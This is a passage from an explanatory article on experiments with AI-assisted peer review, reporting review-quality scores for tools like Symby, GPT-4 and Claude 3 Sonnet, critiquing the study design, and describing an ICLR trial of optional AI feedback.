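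Experiments can give better evidence of AI's effects by controlling who uses it. In *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, Livaudais and Iourovitski report a 2024 experiment with 133 participants and 100 manuscripts in physics, mathematics and machine learning. They randomly assigned participants to write reviews or to rate the quality of reviews from 0 to 5. Reviews that people wrote without AI averaged 3.3.

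| AI tool | AI alone | AI with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Symby | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Every combination scored higher than either the human or the tool alone. But the raters judged how good the reviews seemed, not whether they identified the faults or reached the right verdict. The analysis also didn't account for the fact that several reviews could be of the same manuscript, which can make chance differences look more reliable than they are. The researchers developed Symby, the tool that did best, and may commercialise similar technology.

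Merely mentioning AI changed people's behaviour. The researchers told half the reviewers that their reviews might include AI help, whether or not they did. Those reviewers' work scored 3.6, compared with 3.2 for the others. Raters who knew that AI might be involved gave an average score of 3.0, compared with 3.7 from those who didn't. If the researchers randomly chose whom to tell, these differences are good evidence that the mention of AI caused them. But they concern the effect of knowing that AI might be involved, not of reading its verdict.

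Neither study measured whether AI assistance makes people miss the same faults as the model. Researchers could test this by planting errors in papers, randomly choosing which reviewers see an AI review that misses some of them, and comparing what the reviewers find. Until then, an editor can protect a reviewer's independence by asking for a verdict before showing the AI's. A randomised trial at ICLR, which Zhu and colleagues summarise, offered optional AI feedback on about 20,000 reviews that people had already written, and 27% of reviewers made changes. The updated reviews were about 80 words longer and evaluators found them more informative, but that doesn't show that their verdicts were more accurate.
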